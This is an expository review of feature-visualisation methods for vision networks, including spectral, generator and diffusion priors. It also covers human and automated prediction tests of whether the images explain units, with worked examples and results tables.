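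A natural spectrum isn't enough to keep the result in the space of natural images, although Fel and colleagues write that the constraint does this. An image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like a cloudy texture. Waves that have no effect on the unit also keep their full strength and starting phase, so they can clutter the picture. To reduce this clutter, Fel and colleagues average the gradients over the whole search and make regions with small gradients transparent.

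### Natural-looking images without a generator

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained coherent images without fixing the spectrum or training a generator. They build an image from layers of different resolution:

x = ½ + ½·tanh(Σ resize(Pᵣ)), summed over the resolutions r

Each Pᵣ is an r × r grid of colours enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the Pᵣ together, averaging over random shifts and added noise.

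This gives coarse patterns an advantage. One value in the 7 × 7 layer controls a block of roughly 1,024 pixels, so its gradient is about the sum of theirs. That sum is about 1,024 times the gradient of one pixel if brightening each pixel would raise the score equally, but the gradients cancel if they alternate in sign. The finest layer can still produce any pattern of pixels, so noise remains possible but grows more slowly. Fort and Whitaker report that the power of each frequency in their images falls with roughly the square of the frequency, as it does in photographs. In their comparison, optimising pixels directly gave noise, using random transformations with several models gave some structure, and the picture became coherent only when the layers were added.

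The optimisation target was the similarity between an image and a written description, as measured by CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. This similarity is a single number, so it counts as a unit, but the result does not show that the method works for individual neurons or channels. Most runs combined three CLIP models, so the resulting pictures do not explain any single model.

They also subtracted a multiple of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because the search otherwise tended to produce images containing the written description. This penalty makes the pictures look better but suppresses useful evidence that written words excite the models.

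### Searching the outputs of a generator

A generator restricts the search much more. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched for a code y that a generator G turns into a strongly activating image:

y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The researchers used a code y of 4,096 numbers, the size of a late layer in CaffeNet. The generator G had learned to convert that layer's responses back into photographs. Its training rewarded outputs that were close to the original pixels, produced similar responses in CaffeNet and fooled a second network trained to detect generated images. The search changed only y, keeping G fixed, and the researchers kept each number in y within a range typical of photographs.

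The pictures had more natural colours and more coherent objects than those from earlier methods did. For outputs such as "bell pepper", this suggests that the fragments came partly from the pixel search and that the network represents more than local details. But the generator could also have supplied the missing shape.

To test this, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained three networks to recognise 2,000 classes. Half the classes contained ordinary photographs. The other half contained copies that the researchers had altered in one of three ways:

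- They cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them.
- They swapped the colour channels.
- They blurred the photographs.

The researchers used the same generator for every class and obtained ordinary objects for the ordinary classes and cut-up, miscoloured or blurred ones for the altered classes. The unit therefore influences shape, colour and sharpness, and the generator can produce some unnatural images. However, the alterations were easy to see and affected every training image in a class. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and did not test whether the generator adds smaller details or ordinary backgrounds.

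The generator also limits the quality of the pictures. They were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose designs differ from CaffeNet's, and the generator produced poor faces of people and animals even for CaffeNet. A poor picture may therefore indicate a poor match between generator and network. The researchers chose the search settings by how good the pictures looked, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was.

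They also argued that if a synthetic image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. This inference is weak when the generator was trained on photographs of mowers on grass, because the grass could come from the generator.

A narrower generator makes the difficulty more obvious. Suppose a researcher takes a network trained on celebrity faces and maximises the activation of one channel, first over pixels and then over the outputs of a StyleGAN2 generator trained on faces. The pixel search may return a texture, but the generator search will nearly always return a face, whether the channel responds to faces or to a texture that also occurs in hair.

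### The three-value unit under different priors

The unit a(x) = x₁ + 3·x₃ shows how different priors change the answer. Its three inputs are now the strengths of three waves in an image, and the third wave is a fine detail that is faint in the data. As before, x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and x₂ does not affect the unit.

| Method | Images it can return | Result | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
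| L2 penalty with λ = 1 | Any | (0.5, 0, 1.5) | 5 |
| Steps scaled by each wave's variance, stopped when x₁ reaches 1 | Any | (1, 0, 0.0003) | 1.00 |
| Strengths fixed at 1, 1 and 0.01, signs free | Eight combinations of signs | (1, 1 or −1, 0.01) | 1.03 |
| Generator that reproduces the data exactly | The four images in the data | (1, 1, 0.01) | 1.03 |

The scaled steps correspond to Fourier coordinates. A search that takes these steps from zero reveals the cause x₁ without the correlate x₂, but only because it stops early. x₃ would need over 3,000 times as many steps to reach the same strength, and the picture would then contain the fine detail as well.

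Fixing the strengths corresponds to MACO. This prevents x₃ from dominating, but x₂ appears at full strength with an arbitrary sign, so a researcher would need several runs to discover that x₂ doesn't matter. With the generator, more runs would not reveal this, because x₂ always accompanies x₁.

### Matching the features of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, no longer maximise the activation directly. They search for an image whose features, in several layers of the network, are distributed like those of real reference images. For a class output, the references are random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most. The procedure for each channel is as follows:

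1. Sort the channel's activations in each reference image from highest to lowest, then average them rank by rank.
2. Sort the channel's activations in the current synthetic image.
3. Set the highest reference value as the target for the highest activation, the next reference value as the target for the next activation, and so on.
4. Change the image to reduce the mean squared difference from these targets.

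The method also applies small penalties on roughness and the L2 norm. Suppose the activations at four positions are 5, 1, 4 and 0, and the averaged reference values are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Matching them by rank gives targets of 3, 0, 1 and 0. The channel is strongly active at two positions but should be at only one, so the search reduces the repetition. Since sorting discards positions, it places little restriction on where each feature appears. Görgün and colleagues report that all the methods they tested, including theirs, have difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

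The result is a kind of composite of dataset examples, so it can include features that often appear alongside what the unit detects but don't cause its response. If grass appears in most patches that activate a unit for an animal's face, matching all the features will reproduce the grass. To avoid this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that feature contributed to the target unit's response. In their example of an ear detector, the background strongly activated one earlier channel, but that channel had low relevance, so the weighting reduced its influence. The method can therefore separate some causes of a unit's response from correlates, provided that the relevance scores are accurate.

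### Diffusion models

A diffusion model creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Zhou and colleagues describe two methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, that use a diffusion model controlled by text. These methods search for a prompt c whose images activate the unit strongly on average:

c* = argmax E[a(x)], for images x generated from c

DiffExplainer can optimise continuous vectors that take the place of words, while DEXTER optimises words themselves. The domain of both methods contains only images that some prompt can produce, which may exclude textures or combinations that language describes poorly. Zhou and colleagues prove that, at the same average activation, the best prompt's distribution is further from natural images than the tilted distribution is, by at least the divergence between the prompt's distribution and the tilted one. When they tried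 DEXTER on a feature that appeared to respond to wings, DEXTER's best image had an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. They tested only one feature with one implementation, so the result does not establish how DEXTER performs in general.

Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses the unit's activation to guide a diffusion model without a prompt:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
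2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the finished image x̂₀ from the current noisy one.
3. Take the model's usual step towards a less noisy image.
4. Add a multiple of the gradient of a(x̂₀), which moves the image towards a higher activation.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the noise is gone.

The aim is to sample from the tilted distribution, in which strongly activating images are more probable. Exact sampling would require knowing how the tilt affects the distribution at every noise level. EnergyDPS approximates this effect using the activation of the estimated finished image, and turns off the guidance if the activation exceeds a chosen limit. Its samples therefore may not have all the properties that Zhou and colleagues prove for the tilted distribution.

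The strength of the guidance also affects what the picture shows. For one feature, weakly activating samples contained green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court. More strongly activating samples consistently contained a tennis ball, but their surroundings varied more, so an explanation based only on the strongest samples would have missed the court.

### What the comparison scores measure

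Researchers compare these methods by the activation they reach, the quality of the pictures and the pictures' distance from real images. A common measure of distance is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of a network's responses to two sets of images. Lower values mean the sets are more alike. Fel and colleagues also use a plausibility score based on how far each picture lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers, and lower scores are again better.

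On both measures, MACO did better than Fourier coordinates on all three networks they tested. They then removed parts of each method and measured the effect on FlexiViT, a vision transformer:

| Method | Class score reached | Plausibility score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 571.68 | 211.0 |
| MACO without transparency | 5.05 | 617.9 | 208.1 |
| MACO without transparency or crops | 8.18 | 680.1 | 299.2 |
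| MACO without transparency, crops or noise | 11.7 | 707.3 | 324.5 |
| Fourier coordinates | 3.22 | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| Fourier coordinates without transformations | 12.4 | 735.9 | 312.5 |

Within each method, removing the random transformations more than doubled the activation and made the pictures less natural. Changing the method can improve both activation and naturalness, since full MACO had a higher class score than Fourier coordinates with transformations and its pictures were closer to photographs.

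Görgün and colleagues also tested separately whether the network under study and CLIP assigned each picture to the intended class. These are their results for ResNet50. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics.

| Method | Correctly classified by ResNet50 (%) | FID | Correctly classified by CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates | 21.30 | 422.44 | 6.73 |
| MACO | 29.43 | 360.74 | 12.87 |
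| DeepInversion | 100.00 | 35.76 | 29.90 |
| VITAL | 99.90 | 58.79 | 66.62 |
| Real photographs | not reported | not reported | 69.11 |

MACO's low accuracy is surprising, because the method maximises the class output directly. Fel and colleagues had found that other networks correctly classified 48 to 97 per cent of its pictures. The two teams studied different networks, and Görgün and colleagues used a smaller image size for MACO. These differences may explain part of the gap, so it would be unwise to treat either set of figures as a fixed property of the method.

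None of these scores shows that a picture is a good explanation. A method that ignored the unit and returned a random photograph of the class would do very well on FID, plausibility and CLIP accuracy, but would reveal nothing about which parts of the photograph affect the unit. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective, since VITAL is designed to imitate the features of real images.

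Fel and colleagues recognise a related problem with their scores. A picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a misleading pattern that the network relies on, and it would then score worse.

Human ratings can share this weakness. In a study with 58 participants, Görgün and colleagues asked how well pictures of units inside a network matched the image patches that activated those units most. VITAL received far more high ratings than MACO, but its search had used such patches as references. In another part of the study, participants described pictures of class outputs without seeing the class name, and their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closest to the correct name. This is better evidence that people can recognise the class, but it does not show what the network uses to detect it.

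### The comparison on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues compared MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen features of the image model DINOv3. The features came from a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They tuned every method to reach about the same activation as the top four dataset examples, so the activations in the table confirm that the tuning worked but can't be used to rank the methods.

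QualiCLIP and NRQM estimate image quality automatically. Four human raters and two AI raters, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw four pictures at a time without knowing which method had made them. They described what the pictures had in common and scored how clear the shared concept was from 1 to 4.

| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
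| QualiCLIP | 0.4228 | 0.3259 | 0.5791 |
| NRQM | 4.4869 | 6.7460 | 6.7821 |
| Mean human rating | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 rating | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini rating | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS clearly had the highest QualiCLIP score, but its NRQM score was almost the same as DiffExplainer's. All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average. The published human means match the averages of only the first three human raters. With the fourth included, the means are 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS, so EnergyDPS is still well ahead but MACO is now above DiffExplainer. The human raters disagreed considerably about MACO, and their individual averages ranged from 1.02 to 2.77.

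EnergyDPS's advantage over MACO should also be interpreted cautiously, because Zhou and colleagues describe their version of MACO as optimising pixels directly while keeping the result stable under simple transformations. They do not mention a fixed spectrum, which defines Fel and colleagues' method. On features from a later layer, EnergyDPS and MACO had nearly identical QualiCLIP scores (0.4283 and 0.4274), though EnergyDPS still had a much higher NRQM score.

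The raters did not score dataset examples, so the study cannot show whether the generated pictures are clearer than photographs. It also did not test whether the concept the raters saw was the one that activated the feature. The raters' descriptions agreed most for EnergyDPS, but people can agree on a concept that only correlates with the feature's activation as easily as on one that causes it.

### Whether the picture shows the unit or the prior

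Most of the content of a natural-looking picture with a high activation may still come from the prior. To show the danger of adding a second goal to the search, Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model with both a feature's activation and CLIP's similarity to a description of a great white shark. As they strengthened the second goal, the similarity score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content of the pictures changed greatly, but the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They found the same when they steered the pictures towards a chosen reference image.

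Zhou and colleagues conclude that the picture can end up showing an extra goal instead of the feature. Their result also matters for priors, because if very different images activate a feature equally, the prior has to determine which one a search returns.

In another test, they replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on faces. The quality scores fell from 0.5791 to 0.4790 on QualiCLIP and from 6.7821 to 6.7421 on NRQM. Both stayed above MACO's scores, even though a model of faces is poorly suited to explaining features that respond to wings or tennis balls. The scores evidently reflect the polish that a diffusion model gives its images, whether or not the model can generate what activates the unit.

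Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural prior can miss unnatural evidence. This limitation is especially serious if the network relies on non-robust features, because a diffusion model might omit those faint patterns or reproduce them in a form people can't see.

The pictures depend on the unit as well as the prior. When the same sampler made the pictures, GPT-5.4 gave those of transcoder features an average clarity score of 2.90 and those of individual neurons 2.24. If the diffusion model had supplied all the content, the type of unit should have made no difference.

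A generator can also reveal unexpected behaviour in a network. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe using one to find images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. They then edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch. The network's caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed that the branch could produce the caption without one.

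## Experiments in which people predict a unit's response

A picture can look clear and natural without giving the viewer any correct information about the unit, so prediction tests measure what viewers learn. Participants study images meant to explain a unit, then judge how strongly the unit responds to new images, and the researchers compare these judgements with the actual activations.

### Choosing between two photographs

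Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran such a test on Inception V1, the classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They treated each channel, averaged over all positions in the image, as one unit. A full trial had four steps:

1. The participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit on one side of the screen, and nine that activated it very weakly on the other. All 18 were either photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method.
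2. Two new photographs, the queries, appeared in the centre. One came from the photographs that activated the unit most and the other from those that activated it least.
3. The participant chose the query that they thought activated the unit more, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. There was no time limit.
4. The screen showed the correct answer.

Random guessing would be correct half the time. For each unit, the strongly activating photographs, both references and queries, came from the 110 out of 50,000 that activated it most.

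Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. The second experiment covered 80 units, varied the number of reference images, and had 23 participants, 13 of whom did not know about convolutional networks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, plus or minus two standard errors.

| Experiment and references | Natural references | Synthetic references |
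|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 92 ± 2 | 82 ± 4 |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 91 ± 3 | 72 ± 4 |
| Second experiment, one strong | 73 ± 4 | 65 ± 5 |

Participants did little better than chance without reference images, so synthetic images clearly helped. Natural images helped more in every condition, but how much more is less certain, because the score with synthetic images differed by ten points between the two experiments while the score with natural images hardly changed.

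Participants also answered faster and more confidently with natural reference images. In the first experiment, their correct answers took about 3.7 seconds less on average with photographs than with synthetic images. Several said in interviews that the synthetic images were tiring to interpret. Participants disagreed widely about how well the synthetic images fitted the photographs that activated the same unit.

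The units came from all nine of the network's main modules, from early ones that respond to stripes and colours to late ones that respond to parts of objects. Photographs were more useful in most modules. Experts and lay people performed about equally well, and both groups did better with photographs.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published examples of synthetic images give too favourable an impression. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment had been picked by Olah and colleagues, or by the experimenters, because their synthetic images were easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the results for synthetic images and photographs (p = 0.035). Even on the hand-picked units, participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

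The average hides large differences between units. For one unit, four of ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per unit are too few to be sure of either result, but they suggest that a researcher could miss useful information by looking at only one kind of image.

### Whether the test favours photographs

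The queries were always photographs and came from the same extremes of the ranking as the natural references. With natural references, participants could therefore compare photographs with photographs and rely on anything the top images had in common. If a unit responds to birds and most bird photographs include a branch, someone who looks for branches will usually choose the right query, even if branches have no effect on the unit.

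The three-pixel unit, a(x) = x₁ + 3·x₃, shows how much participants' accuracy can depend on the choice of queries. Suppose a participant sees one reference and always picks the query with the higher cosine similarity to it. The natural reference is the highest-activating image in the data, (1, 1, 0.01). The synthetic reference is the highest-activating input in the L2 ball around zero, (0.32, 0, 0.95). In each pair below, the first query activates the unit more.

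| Pair of queries | Activations | Choice with natural reference | Choice with synthetic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −0.01) and (−1, −1, −0.01) | 0.97 and −1.03 | First (correct) | First (correct) |
| (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) | 1 and −1 | No preference | First (correct) |
| (−1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) | 2 and −2 | Second (wrong) | First (correct) |

The first pair comes from the data, like the queries in the experiment. Both references lead to the right choice, but the correct query has a cosine of almost 1 with the natural reference and only 0.22 with the synthetic one. A person who judges similarity imprecisely would therefore make more mistakes with the synthetic reference.

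The other pairs don't occur in the data. In the second, one query shows a bird without a branch and the other shows a branch without a bird, so the natural reference can't help people choose between them. In the third, x₃ is strong enough to outweigh x₁, and the natural reference leads people to the wrong answer. Photographs can therefore be better for predicting responses to photographs, even if Olah and colleagues are right that optimisation shows causes more precisely.

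Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that their queries favoured natural references. They replied that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural inputs, so those are the inputs to test. They chose queries with extreme activations to make the task as easy as possible and estimate an upper limit on how helpful the images can be. They warned that the results might not hold for less extreme queries.

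This is a good reason to use natural queries, but they limit the conclusion to what excites the unit on real data. Synthetic queries would test whether people can predict its response beyond real data. Using only synthetic queries would introduce the opposite bias, because they would resemble the synthetic references more closely. A balanced experiment would pair each kind of reference with each kind of query. If natural references helped people more than synthetic ones only when the queries were also natural, resemblance would probably explain much of their advantage.

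Perturbed query images would test more directly whether participants can identify what causes a unit to respond. A researcher could remove the branch from a photograph of a bird on a branch and ask participants whether the unit's activation falls. The change would have to be visible, since participants cannot distinguish two copies of a photograph that differ only by a faint adversarial perturbation.

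The choice of queries seems to matter. In Hamblin and colleagues' test of feature accentuation, the queries were unlike the unit's top dataset example and photographs had no advantage, though that test also differed in other ways.

Borowski and colleagues found that their synthetic reference images typically activated a unit about ten times as much as the photographs chosen as references. Stopping the optimisation early produced images that matched the photographs' activations, but these images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features. Simply equalising the activations would therefore not have made the comparison fairer.

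### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation isolates the causes of a unit's response. If so, synthetic images should help people predict how the response changes when a cause is removed. In a photo of a bird on a branch, for example, covering the bird will lower the activation of a unit that responds to birds, but covering the branch will not.

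Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked participants to choose which of two altered copies of a photograph activated a unit in Inception V1 more. The original photograph strongly activated the unit. Each copy had a plain square covering about 16 per cent of the image, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants saw the original alongside both copies.

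Fifty online participants took part in each of five conditions, which differed only in the reference images:

- nine synthetic images;
- nine strongly activating photographs;
- five photographs and four synthetic images;
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the square region that activated the unit most;
- no references.

Each participant answered 18 main questions, one for each of 18 units spread over the network's layers.

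Participants were right 60 ± 3 per cent of the time without references and 67 ± 4 per cent with synthetic images. They averaged 66 or 67 per cent in the other three conditions. Every kind of reference was significantly better than none, but synthetic images had no significant advantage over the other kinds. Combining them with photographs did not help either. The two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher on the same test.

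These results count against the practical claim that synthetic images help people identify causes better than photographs do. They are weaker evidence about whether synthetic images contain information about the causes. The margins of error are consistent with a difference of about five points in either direction, and three features of the experiment may have hidden a larger difference.

People could often guess correctly without knowing anything about the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a rule that always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered. Three of the researchers labelled the main objects, and the rule was right 63 per cent of the time on average across their labels. With a majority vote among the three, it was right 70 per cent of the time, more often than the online participants were with any kind of reference.

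Second, the partly blurred photographs showed people the most important region of every reference image, yet helped them no more than ordinary photographs did. The main difficulty may therefore be applying what they have learned to a new photograph. If so, a better explanation of the unit would have little effect on the score.

Third, a square tests only which region matters. It can't separate the effect of a bird's colour from that of its texture, because it covers both, and it may also cover part of the branch. In some trials the two squares had similar effects on the activation, so there was little difference to predict. Accuracy tended to rise when the effects differed more. The researchers note that other interventions could be more precise.

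Before this experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original test online with 260 people, using only one of the network's four types of channel. Participants were right 84 ± 3 per cent of the time with photographs and 65 ± 3 per cent with synthetic images. The advantage of photographs therefore extends beyond a small group in a laboratory. The task also matters, since the same two kinds of reference image produced a gap of 19 points in this test and none in the later experiment.

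Photographs no longer helped participants more than synthesised images did when the task was to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's response. This would be expected if part of their earlier advantage came from resembling the test images, or from showing features that correlate with the unit's response without causing it. But the covering task was also harder in general, so the result doesn't prove that explanation.

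### Other networks and less extreme photographs

Olah and colleagues' method was developed largely on GoogLeNet, so the results might have been specific to that network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for units from nine networks. These included larger convolutional networks, two vision transformers, networks trained on 400 million images, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations. They tested 84 randomly chosen units in each network and collected about 30 answers per unit.

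With photographs as references, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. No network was significantly easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old, and the newest designs were slightly harder. A larger network or training set did not make individual units easier to interpret.

Photographs led to more correct answers than synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared the two, including the robust ResNet-50. Synthetic images were significantly more helpful for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, and the gap between the two domains was smaller. People can evidently use the clearer patterns that robust training produces to predict activations.

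For synthetic images, participants' accuracy fell as the networks became better classifiers. Units in the newer networks may be harder to explain, or the method of generating the images may have suited them less well. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they could not revisit every choice that earlier researchers had made for GoogLeNet.

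They did not test synthetic images for the vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to make them. Methods such as MACO have since produced recognisable images for these networks, so this obstacle is smaller than it was in 2023.

To find out whether the results depended on extreme queries, the researchers also used photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation as queries for two of the networks, keeping the references the same. Accuracy with natural references dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, which is still a very high activation, and accuracy with synthetic references fell almost to chance.

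High scores in the original test therefore don't mean that people understand how a unit responds in general. In a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile, and nine top images are a poor guide even to responses within that top 1%. Synthetic images provided almost no help once the queries were more moderate, which counts against the idea that they did worse only because the queries were extreme.

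The moderate photographs may have activated the units for different reasons from the top ones. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this unlikely because the activations formed a single smooth peak instead of separate groups. This evidence is not conclusive, because a polysemantic unit's activations for two kinds of image can overlap and form one peak.

A unit that was easy to interpret with one kind of image was not always easy with the other. Scores for the two kinds of image were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general pattern.

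### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that using human participants to test the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone would cost about 25,000 dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a formula based on DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements.

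Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. For a query q, the formula calculates its average similarity to each set, written s(q, E⁺) and s(q, E⁻), and subtracts the second from the first:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

If q⁺ is the query that really activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other, the probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α·(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

where σ is the function 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number t into a probability, and α controls how decisively the formula responds to a difference. The *machine interpretability score* is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries.

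For example, suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.5. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.3, Δ(q⁻) is −0.15, and the difference is 0.45. With α = 6, p is about 0.94. If each query were as similar to the strong references as to the weak ones, p would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

Across individual units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy in the earlier experiments. Random variation would limit the correlation to about 0.82, because each unit had only about 30 human answers. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. The 236 people who took the test did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

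The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, a relationship that the study of nine networks had not found using photographs.

The formula's success also suggests that people solve the task by comparing how the images look. The formula makes only this comparison, with no information about why the network responds to the images, and it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the data allow. Visual matching may therefore be enough to explain most of the differences in accuracy between units. A high score would then mean that a unit's top photographs look alike and differ from its bottom ones. The searches along random directions showed that top images can look alike even when a direction has no special role in the network.

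The main results use photographs as references, so they don't compare photographs with synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the formula can also be applied to synthetic images, but caution that different kinds of explanation may need different settings. A lower score for synthetic images could therefore reflect the similarity measure as well as how useful the images are to people.

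### Sparse autoencoder features in newer image models

More recent prediction tests often study sparse autoencoder features and use language models in place of most human participants. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a test of this kind from research on language models. They applied it to autoencoders trained on three image models based on the vision transformer: DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary ViT. For each feature, the procedure was:

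1. Find the ten photographs that activate the feature most, divide each into a grid of 16 patches, and have a captioning model describe every patch.
2. Give a language model the descriptions and activations for five of the photographs, and ask it what concept the feature responds to.
3. Give it the descriptions for the other five photographs and five random ones, without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation in each patch.
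4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The model has to predict how strongly the feature responds and where, which is harder than choosing between two photographs. A perfect score is 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. For one combination, randomly shuffling the descriptions reduced the score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the descriptions contained useful information.

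Low scores don't necessarily mean the features are hard to interpret. A short description omits much of what a patch shows, and most of the concepts the language model proposed were rather general. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the descriptions, the proposed concept or the predictions could lower the score.

They also asked 16 people to do the task for two features. Most participants correctly identified the themes as "branches" and "water", but found it much harder to predict the activations. Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Recognising what the top images have in common is evidently not enough to predict a feature's response in detail.

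Across 14 images, the people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This sample is too small to establish that the model is a good substitute for people. The automated score also did not correlate strongly with other common measures of how interpretable a feature is, so a different measure could rank the same autoencoders differently.

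Chiaburu and colleagues used only natural images, so they did not repeat the comparison with synthetic ones. Gu and colleagues did not make the comparison either, because the language model that made the predictions was never given edited images on their own. Zhou and colleagues showed people synthetic images but asked them to rate clarity, not to make predictions. These studies therefore leave open whether the advantage of photographs in convolutional networks extends to sparse autoencoder features in vision transformers.

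## Tests on units whose function is known

The prediction experiments measured whether a picture helped people, but not whether it portrayed the unit correctly. Checking that requires knowing what the unit does from another source. Researchers know which class each classifier output has learned to recognise, and they have worked out how certain units detect curves. They have also planted unusual behaviour in networks to see whether people can discover it.

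### Comparing synthetic images and photographs layer by layer

The "cat" output of a classifier responds to photographs of cats, presumably by way of intermediate units that respond to such things as fur and paws. Geirhos and colleagues argued that a synthetic image that explains how the network recognises cats should activate many of the same intermediate units as a photograph of a cat. They tested this on Inception V1 as follows:

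1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten synthetic images for each class output with Olah and colleagues' method.
2. Run these images and photographs of the classes through the network, leaving out photographs that the network misclassifies.
3. In each layer, measure how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a synthetic image and a photograph of the same class.

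They compared only a sample of the pairs, because they estimated that comparing all photographs of different classes would take about 1,800 years.

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. If no two activations are equal, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of activations in the layer and dᵢ is the difference between the ranks of activation i for the two images. Suppose that five activations are 9, 4, 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph and 60, 3, 5, 1 and 0 for a synthetic image. The second and third swap ranks, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The very high activation of 60 makes no difference, which is useful because synthetic images often activate units far more strongly than photographs do.

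Geirhos and colleagues then rescaled the result for each layer:

s = (ρ(synthetic) − ρ(different)) / (ρ(same) − ρ(different))

Here ρ(same) and ρ(different) are the average correlations between photographs of the same class and of different classes. A synthetic cat scores 0 if it resembles photographs of cats no more than photographs of other things do, and 1 if it resembles photographs of cats as much as another photograph of a cat does.

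The score was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. The rise is partly a product of the method, since the search directly increases the activation of the class output.

The low scores for synthetic images may arise because such images are unfamiliar to the network. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues measured the similarity between photographs from two other datasets, one with new photographs of the ImageNet classes and one with only objects outside those classes. In nearly all layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets were still much more similar to each other than synthetic images were to ordinary photographs. A moderate change in the data therefore doesn't explain the low scores. The much larger difference between photographs and synthetic images could still explain them, because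 both datasets contain only photographs. Drawings or cartoons of the same classes would be a more informative control.

### Whether an informative image must follow the same path

A score near 0 is less damaging in early layers than it seems, because photographs of the same class may have little in common there, and the two ends of the scale can then lie close together. If the average correlation is 0.30 for different classes and 0.32 for the same class, a synthetic image at 0.30 scores 0 and one at 0.32 scores 1. Geirhos and colleagues excluded the few layers where the gap was below 0.01. They also accept that a good synthetic image may differ from photographs in its simplest features, such as edges and colours. Their stronger evidence is that scores were also low in middle layers, where units are thought to respond to parts of objects.

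The measure also depends on position, because it compares every activation in the layer (802,816 in the largest), including those of the same channel at different places in the image. A synthetic image that activates the right channels in unusual places could therefore score poorly. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much this matters.

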